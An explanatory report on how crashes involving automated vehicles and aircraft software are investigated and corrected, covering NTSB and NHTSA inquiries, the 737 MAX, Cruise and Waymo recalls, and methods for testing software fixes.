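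The averages are most relevant to the choice of remedy. Average human drivers would have had about three more injury crashes per million miles over the same distance, so suspending the whole fleet could lead to around a dozen more injury crashes a week at its mid-2026 mileage. This is a strong reason not to take every vehicle off the road over one flaw. But it doesn't justify leaving the flaw in place, because the company can keep nearly all of the safety benefit while engineers work on a fix by keeping its vehicles away from schools at the start and end of the school day.

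## Investigating a failure

Engineers must identify a flaw before they can correct it, and a crash seldom reveals it directly. The people involved may also give a wrong account. In June 2026 a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded the driver had overridden the software by fully pressing the accelerator.

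### From the recordings to the cause

Investigators must first preserve the evidence. An automated driving system may keep its raw sensor data only briefly, and a restart or software update can overwrite what is left. Investigators copy the recordings, the software's internal messages, the exact software and map versions, the settings, the sensor calibration and any exchange with remote staff, then work only from the copies. They need the raw data because a log of labelled objects contains only the software's interpretation of the scene.

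Investigators should next build a timeline on a single clock. The clocks in cameras, brakes and remote-assistance computers often differ slightly, and an error of half a second can make a response appear to come before its cause. Each entry should show whether a device recorded it, an analyst calculated it or a witness remembered it.

A good timeline also shows what the software planned and predicted alongside what happened. In an inquiry into a Waymo crash, NHTSA asked the company for video starting 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the vehicle's planned paths, its speed and acceleration, and the paths it predicted for other road users. Any developer could use that request as a template.

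Investigators then read the timeline forwards, looking for the first wrong assumption that affected what the vehicle did. Many wrong assumptions are harmless, such as classifying a parked van as a parked lorry. When investigators find one that mattered, they look for the rule that produced it, such as Uber's rule that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

To test a different design, engineers change one rule, rerun the event and see whether the outcome improves. They should vary the speeds and positions, since a change that works only for the exact recorded event has little use. They should also test the changed software in ordinary driving, because a vehicle that brakes for everything would pass the rerun tests.

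Finally, investigators ask why earlier reviews missed the assumption. They look for the document that contains it, the person who approved it and the test that should have exposed it, and they check whether anyone had reported a milder version of the event. The team needs a better specification if nobody wrote the assumption down, or a better review if it was written down but never tested. Either way, engineers should search the rest of the software for the same assumption.

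### Three kinds of investigator

Congress gave the NTSB the job of finding the probable causes of transport accidents and recommending ways to prevent more, but the agency cannot force anyone to carry out its recommendations. Under its own rules, it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information. The agency also invites organisations with relevant knowledge to take part as "parties", although they have an interest in the result. It can enforce limits on them, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from one investigation for releasing information early.

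NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation examines whether a whole population of vehicles has a safety defect. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the agency said it would assess the scope of the problem and look for similar incidents. In the same inquiry, Topka, the office's director, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it planned a recall.

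An NHTSA investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, the first stage before the agency can demand a recall (Shepardson, Reuters, 2024). The second stage, an engineering analysis, is more detailed. The agency can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier remedy worked. Many investigations end without a recall order. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) describes one that began with 22 reports, including 17 collisions. NHTSA closed it after 14 months, citing two recalls that Waymo had already issued.

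A company can start its own inquiry within minutes, with full access to the software and the people who wrote it. It also has the most to lose from the findings, and it decides how much to publish beyond what the law requires.

| | NTSB | NHTSA | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Why did this accident happen? | Do these vehicles have a safety defect? | What failed, and how do we fix it? |
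| Power | Can demand evidence, can only recommend changes | Can demand evidence, order a recall and seek penalties | Can change or withdraw the product at once |
| Usual result | Public report with a probable cause | Recall, or a closed file | Internal report and software update |
| Main weakness | Slow, and nobody has to follow its advice | Looks for a defect, so may leave wider causes alone | Conflict of interest |

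### Warsaw, 1993: when an aircraft has landed

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The A320 slows down partly by using ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to remove their lift, and reverse thrust from the engines. Its software allowed the spoilers to extend fully only if the aircraft's weight had compressed both main landing-gear legs, or if the wheels were turning at the equivalent of at least 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both legs to be compressed. These conditions were meant to prevent deployment in flight. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, and all 223 people on board died.

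The Warsaw crew had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They flew faster than usual and banked slightly to the right against an expected crosswind, but by then the wind was behind them. According to the Polish accident commission's report, the right landing gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, the landing gear carried too little weight and the wheels were sliding on water instead of spinning up, so neither condition for detecting a landing was met. The software followed its rule and treated the aircraft as still flying.

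By a rough calculation, earlier braking could well have kept the aircraft on the runway. The aircraft covered 755 m in nine seconds, or about 84 m/s. It left the runway 1,275 m later at about 72 knots (37 m/s), so its average deceleration was (84² − 37²) ÷ (2 × 1,275) ≈ 2.2 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 1,600 m to stop, and it had 2,030 m left when the right leg touched down. The true margin was smaller, because an aircraft brakes less well on one leg than on two.

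The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. It added that design features had limited their use of the brakes, and that the manual gave too little information about the longer landing distance. Airbus later reduced the load required on each leg. The original rule covered only "flying" and "landed". On later A320s, the spoilers also extend partly in the state between the two, when one leg is compressed and the pilots have selected reverse thrust. This helps press the other leg onto the runway.

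### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a quick pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a software function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. It could do this again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

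Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and begin to respond within about three seconds, so its safety assessment rated the hazard as only moderately serious. Because of that rating, Boeing accepted the use of a single sensor.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, and 157 people died.

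Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB examined those assumptions in a separate report in September 2019. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to MCAS moving the tail, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that would trigger this movement. The fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so real crews had to find the important problem among several alarms.

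The revised software compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now activates only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. US regulators also required simulator training before airlines could fly the aircraft again. In 2020 Congress passed a law that changed aircraft certification and addressed assumptions about how pilots respond.

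### Delray Beach, 2019: a limit that only the manual enforced

On 1 March 2019, a lorry pulled out across a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a person to supervise, rather than an automated driving system (ADS). The driver had switched it on about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. It struck the trailer at 69 mph without braking, passed underneath and kept going. The driver died.

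Two gaps contributed to this crash. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or its collision-avoidance functions to respond reliably to traffic crossing at that speed. The owner's manual therefore told drivers to use Autopilot's steering on roads without cross traffic, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. Tesla told the NTSB that an ODD did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

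The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Tesla had contributed by failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It also criticised NHTSA for having no way to verify that manufacturers built in such limits.

The NTSB had found much the same after a Tesla hit a crossing lorry at Williston, Florida, in 2016. In 2017 it asked several manufacturers to confine such systems to suitable roads, and Tesla did not formally reply. NHTSA had already closed its own Williston inquiry without finding a defect.

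In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the US to add stronger driver warnings and more checks on use outside suitable roads, but it did not block Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, after further crashes in updated cars. Other stated conditions pose the same difficulty. Condon reports that another NHTSA inquiry, covering 3.2 million Teslas, reached the engineering-analysis stage in 2026. It concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility where the software failed to alert the driver.

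### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then drove about 20 feet towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed its vehicles to move out of the traffic lane after some types of collision and to stay put after others. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

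The vehicle first misidentified where the impact had occurred, but better impact sensors would only partly solve the problem, because the rule treated moving as safe by default. Nothing required the vehicle to account for a pedestrian it had been tracking moments before. A rule to stay still until it had located her would have worked even though it had misclassified the impact.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles and changed the software so that they remain stationary in such cases. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

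Cruise's handling of the evidence did the company as much damage as the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before meetings with officials the next morning. In those meetings, Cruise tried to play the video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and left officials to notice the dragging themselves instead of pointing it out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and admitted in a federal criminal case to filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

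### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. The table gives the position at the end of 2025.

| Recommendation | What followed | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA should require developers testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Submission stayed voluntary. So did a 2020 scheme for sharing test information and a fuller programme that NHTSA proposed in 2025 | No |
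| NHTSA should evaluate the assessments continually, including safeguards against inattentive operators | NHTSA had no compulsory assessments to evaluate | No |
| Arizona should require a test application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattention | A 2021 law relies mainly on companies' own written statements, plus a plan for dealing with police | No |
| Arizona should have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | The state did not create this approval step | No |
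| The association of state motor vehicle administrators should tell states about the crash and encourage similar permits | Its 2020 guidelines advise states to use a permit process | Largely |
| Uber should complete a safety management system for testing | Uber described one in a 2020 safety report, then sold the unit to Aurora, a rival developer | Largely, until the sale |

The two bodies that largely followed the NTSB's recommendations did not need to write new law to do so. Uber also had a strong incentive to comply because it wanted to resume testing. NHTSA and Arizona would have had to impose duties on an industry they were trying to attract or encourage, and both chose lighter rules.

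NHTSA made crash reporting compulsory in 2021, which gives the public far more information than it had in 2018. But crash reports arrive only after a crash, so they don't replace the recommended self-assessment, which would have made Uber explain before the crash how it kept its operators attentive.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, as the agency summarises it, requires a company to report a crash if the company's ADS was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the outcome was serious enough. Qualifying outcomes include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and property damage above a threshold. The list is shorter for driver-assistance systems.

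An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed several duties.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor ADS crashes, reported monthly | Any property damage | Property damage above $1,000 |
| Several companies connected with one crash | Each reports it | One report can be enough |

Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the older monthly reporting requirement, which covered any injury or property damage. Mondaq's *dot and nhtsa announce autonomous vehicle framework* gives the new deadline, and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) covers the end of duplicate reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some people had expected the government to repeal the order altogether, but that its basic structure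 survived.

Duplicate reports added little, and a five-day deadline gives a company time to check its facts. The damage threshold is harder to defend, because crashes that cause little damage can expose serious gaps. Shepardson reports that Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two minor collisions in quick succession in Arizona. The collisions showed that the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. At a higher speed, the same mistake might have injured someone.

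The 2026 change concerns the order's renewal. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information. In May, NHTSA asked for a three-year reinstatement "with modifications" in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A notice in March had drawn 14 comments, and the second comment period ended on 25 June. The modifications appear to be mostly the 2025 changes, so approval would make the lighter version of the order the basis for the next three years.

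### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, says she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large Chevrolet in front. The Waymo vehicle, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

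Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on the fifth day, 28 January, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the evaluation, lists an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Investigators will examine whether the vehicle was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave there, and what the vehicle did after the impact. NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs slightly from the NTSB's description. The final reports should settle this difference, because a line of cars dropping off children is a different warning from a single badly parked vehicle.

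Waymo argues that its software did better than a person would have. It says the vehicle slowed to less than 6 mph before contact, whereas its model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (Wessling, 2026, *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*). Outsiders can't easily verify this comparison without the model's inputs and the vehicle's data. Fast braking shows that the vehicle reacted well once the girl appeared, but NHTSA also wants to know whether it should have been going more slowly before then.

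A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so in the distance a vehicle takes to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, it could stop completely from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph. This ignores reaction time, which would favour the slower vehicle further. The speed limit was 25 mph at the point of impact, which the NTSB places about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If Waymo's figure is right, a vehicle that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would probably have stopped before reaching her. The vehicle was well within the legal limit, so the possible gap is in how the software chose a speed when a queue of cars hid children from view.

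The response after the impact was better than Cruise's. The vehicle stayed in its lane while a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services, and it moved to the kerb only later, at the assistant's direction.

The records available in November 2026 contain no published findings from either inquiry. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned PE26001 on 9 November without reporting an outcome, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no cause. Waymo has answered NHTSA's 12 requests, which cover how it maps school zones, how its vehicles recognise groups of children and which design changes it plans for the next 120 days. The public copy includes the questions but not the answers, which appear to have been redacted.

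### Do investigations prevent repetition?

In two of these cases, a very similar crash had already happened. This seems to contradict the safety argument for investigating a failure, which is that it stops the same thing from happening again.

| Earlier crash | Later crash | Interval | What had changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Tesla, Delray Beach, 2019 | 34 months | Stricter warnings to drivers, but Autopilot still worked on roads with cross traffic |
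| Lion Air, 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | 132 days | Regulators reminded pilots of the procedure, but MCAS was the same |

In both cases, the first remedy left the design in service and relied on people to compensate for it. After the Lion Air crash, the US regulator told crews to follow the existing procedure, which included cutting power to the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. The power apparently came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In December 2018, a US government analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

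Redesign has a better record. The MAX had two MCAS crashes in well under a million flights before regulators grounded it, and it has flown several million since its return without another, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. The evidence for Cruise's correction is much weaker. If the dragging would otherwise recur once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a repeat to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles before it stopped.

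Investigations work best when they lead the maker to change the rule that failed. Other companies are less likely to learn from them, even though they may have the same gap in different software. The NTSB tries to reach those companies through recommendations to regulators, but after the Tempe crash those were the recommendations that were not carried out.

These reports show a tendency to blame the operator. The Warsaw commission listed the crew first among the causes, and the NTSB did the same with the operator in Tempe, although it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the lapse is typical, replacing the person will not remove the risk. Airbus and Uber still changed their designs, so the order of causes did not decide what engineers did. Blaming the operator can do more harm before the report is finished, when believing that better pilots would cope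 makes it seem safe to keep flying. Excusing every operator would also be a mistake, as the Katy recordings show. A fair test is whether another competent person in the same seat would probably have done the same.

Redaction is justified because a company will share less if its rivals can read everything, but it mainly disadvantages outsiders. NHTSA can read how Waymo's vehicles choose a speed near schools, but another developer with the same weakness cannot learn from it. Companies can also claim confidentiality for the details an analyst needs most, which are the narrative in a crash report, the software version and whether the vehicle was within its ODD. A regulator could publish the failed assumption in a sentence or two without revealing any code.

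Investigators lose more information about near misses, because US rules on automated vehicles focus on crashes. A company does not have to file a crash report when its vehicle passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and much of the evidence about Waymo's school-bus violations came from school districts with cameras on their buses. NHTSA can request information about such events once it opens an inquiry, as it did in PE26001, but by then someone has usually noticed the problem. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 that lets pilots report their own mistakes with some protection from penalties.

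Even a good reporting system depends on what people report. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim and landed safely. They logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking control column or the trim problem, so the mechanics worked on the wrong fault and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

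## Correcting a gap and checking the correction

Once engineers know which rule failed, they can add the missing case, change which rule takes priority when two conflict, strengthen the response, shrink the operational design domain (ODD) or bring in a person. Each of these corrections can cause new failures.

| Correction | Example | What speaks for it | New failure it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
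| Add the case | Train the software to recognise cones that close a lane | Supplies what the software lacked | The software finds closures that aren't there, and similar cases stay missing |
| Change which rule wins | Waiting for a school bus outranks making way for other vehicles | Small, quick and easy to review | The rule also wins where it should lose |
| Strengthen the response | Stop for floodwater instead of slowing down | Uses detection the car already has | The car stops for puddles and blocks the road |
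| Shrink the ODD | Keep cars off freeways | Works within hours, before anyone knows the cause | The hazard turns up outside the excluded area |
| Bring in a person | Ask remote assistance whether a bus's signals are on | Can deal with cases nobody listed | The person answers wrongly or too late |

The right correction depends on which step failed. A car that detects floodwater and still drives into it needs a stronger response to the water, not a better detector. A stricter rule about closed lanes would not help a car that fails to recognise them, because the software would never apply the rule.

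Shrinking the ODD is often the best first step, but it has drawbacks. A robotaxi that can't use freeways makes the same trip on city streets, where it meets more pedestrians. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. The restriction also stops the fleet from collecting evidence, because a car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane even if its software is faulty.

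### A harmless rule and a new prediction method

Waymo's school-bus failures came from two parts of the software that each looked reasonable. One was a rule, in place for some time, against impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. Without it, a robotaxi might hold up a bus full of people. The other was a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, introduced in the release of 20 August 2025.

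In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect and its remedy, Waymo explained how the two combined. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule then required the car to move, so it drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

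| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release it as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule |
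| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs it in stages on all affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions. It owns every affected car and installs the software itself, so it had finished the remedy more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

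NHTSA had opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, after a media report about the car that drove round a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. The event in Waymo's table has the same date but may be a different one, because Waymo says that its own monitoring found that event and that the car slowed to 5 mph.

A review of either part alone could easily have missed the problem. The rule passed as long as it used the old predictions, and the new method may well have been more accurate on average. Waymo's monitoring picked up the rise within weeks, but eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last installation. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

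Waymo corrected the ranking so that making way for other vehicles no longer takes priority over staying put for a school bus with active signals. This is a sound choice because it holds whatever the software predicts about the bus. But the report does not mention any change to the predictions. If the software can still wrongly predict that the car is in the way, the same error could make it drive off in other places where it should wait, such as beside a public bus while passengers cross in front. Engineers would need to find every rule that uses that prediction.

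The company also refused to shrink the ODD. Authorities in Texas had asked it to suspend service in school districts, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it considered its recent fixes sufficient. In Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Waymo claims only that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". This is a weak reason to refuse a temporary restriction, because the size of the improvement is unknown.

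### The agent who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo vehicle with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

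Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, bringing the number of human-driven vehicles that passed the bus to five, and nobody was hit.

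The November correction may have worked here. The car had stopped and was waiting, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved off to make way for anyone. The failure came instead through the person who was there to help.

A mistaken "No" to that prompt sends a car past children, which is far more harmful than the short wait caused by a mistaken "Yes". If passing active signals does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that chance was 50% before the car asked, and agents are right 99% of the time, one "No" lowers it to 1%, which is still ten times too high. A second, independent "No" would lower it to 0.01%. But two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, so the car should also stay put whenever its own cameras show flashing lights or an extended arm.

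The five human drivers are relevant to the size of the risk, but they don't make the manoeuvre acceptable. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. Drivers who pass a bus may also mislead an agent, who could reasonably suspect that the bus's signals are off, although the NTSB has not said why this agent answered as they did. A model that learns from recordings of human drivers could learn to pass school buses illegally too.

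The incident happened on an undivided, five-lane stretch of East Oltorf Street with a 35 mph limit, and school buses stop on many roads like it. Keeping robotaxis away from school buildings might not have prevented the incident. A ban on driving along school bus routes at the start and end of the school day would have, but it would also have reduced service much more. Two days later, another incident in Austin involved a bus on a special-needs route.

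### Did the school-bus correction fail?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quoting the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

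Without the total, the word "majority" is hard to interpret, because a majority of incidents after the correction is compatible with either a large improvement or none. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and about 130 million from then until the end of June 2026. If the correction had changed nothing, about 88% of the incidents over the whole period should have come after it. If the share was actually 60%, the rate per mile fell by around 80%. These figures only illustrate the problem, since NHTSA's count may cover a different period and incidents come to light mainly where somebody is filming buses.

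Either way, this is a poor result for a remedy meant to stop the behaviour. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, and Waymo's recall report lists 12 linked to the single behaviour it describes. The totals probably measure different things, since a violation need not lead to a citation.

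Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks, and at that pace the company would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Unless enforcement changed a great deal, something improved. But citations can miss violations because they require a camera or a police officer. Waymo could publish more useful figures on how many times its cars met a bus with active signals and how many times they passed it.

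NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. In that case, the November correction was incomplete, and later changes fixed more of the problem.

Neither federal inquiry had published a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA has closed PE25013 in favour of the query, which could lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of the January incident and intends to issue safety recommendations.

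### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Two recalls from the spring of 2026 began with restrictions on where the cars could drive.

| | Flooded roads (26E026) | Closed freeway lanes (26E035) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Events described | One, on 20 April | 13, from 11 April to 18 May |
| What the cars did | Detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Drove past closure signs or between cones into work zones |
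| What failed | The response | Recognition, the ranking of hazards, or both |
| Restriction | Faster roads, when and where flooding was likely | Freeway driving |
| Final fix | None published by early December 2026 | Software installed from 16 to 29 June |

In the simpler case, TTNews reports, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car drove in at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted operation the same day through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

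The rule "Stop when the water may be impassable" is hard to write well, presumably because of the word "may". A camera shows the water's surface but not its depth, so a cautious car will stop for many puddles it could have crossed, on roads where drivers behind do not expect it. The restriction was also limited because it concerned faster roads. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November several robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco when they couldn't get through flooded streets, and Waymo suspended service. A car stranded in a city street is less dangerous than one that loses control at speed, but it can still block an ambulance.

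The freeway case took more rounds of correction. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

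Waymo's correction combined nearly every option. According to the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistance better able to help. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the software.

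The final fix did not stop the incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days before the correction. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, the recall reports may not list every event, and they describe none between late June and the end of September. Still, it gives little sign of a lasting improvement. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with their frequency.

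California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" that had continued despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

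Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can keep gathering evidence of how the software handles real closures while someone is there to take over.

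### Checking a correction before and after release

Engineers should begin by reproducing the failure in the old software. For the school-bus defect, they could rebuild one of the recorded events in a simulator and run it with all four combinations of rule and prediction method.

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Making way outranks waiting for the bus | Car waits | Car drives on |
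| Waiting for the bus outranks making way | Car waits | Car should wait |

If the car waits in the top right-hand cell, the simulation is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass in the cell below doesn't show that the correction works. If the car drives on in both top cells, the engineers have misunderstood the cause.

They then vary the event. The bus can be ahead, oncoming or across a junction. A lorry can hide the stop arm, other cars can stream past, an ambulance can come up behind, or a remote agent can give the wrong answer. Some variants should require the car to move, such as one where the bus has its lights off. A separate team should withhold some variants from the engineers who write the correction, so that they can't fit it to the test.

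Comparing failures can suggest broader requirements. On the day it filed the freeway recall, Waymo filed another about police directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. The car in Austin and the cars in the December recall had also responded correctly to a signal at first and then moved too soon. A requirement to stay stopped for a signal until there is positive evidence that it has ended would cover all of these cases. It would need a second step for a bus with a broken stop arm, where the car would otherwise wait indefinitely.

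Rerunning old tests guards against changes that break behavior elsewhere. In the August release, for example, a general change to prediction altered what cars did at school buses. One run of each test isn't enough when results vary from run to run. If the new software fails a scenario one time in 20, a single run will miss the failure 95% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Engineers should also replay a large set of ordinary drives through the old and new software and review every difference in the car's behavior, even where no test failed.

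Releasing the correction by itself makes it easier to check. Waymo's November update included other changes to behaviour around school buses. These may have been worthwhile, but they make it harder to tell which change helped.

A staged release limits the harm if the tests missed something. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old software drove past one in 500 buses with active signals, and that each car meets one such bus per school day. By the 3/*n* limit, the fleet needs 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the new rate is below one in 1,000. A hundred cars would take 30 school days, and a thousand cars would take three.

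When an operator releases a safety fix in slow stages, the cars still waiting for it keep the old fault. The operator can restrict those cars until they are updated, for example by keeping them off the road while school buses are running and letting them carry passengers for the rest of the day.

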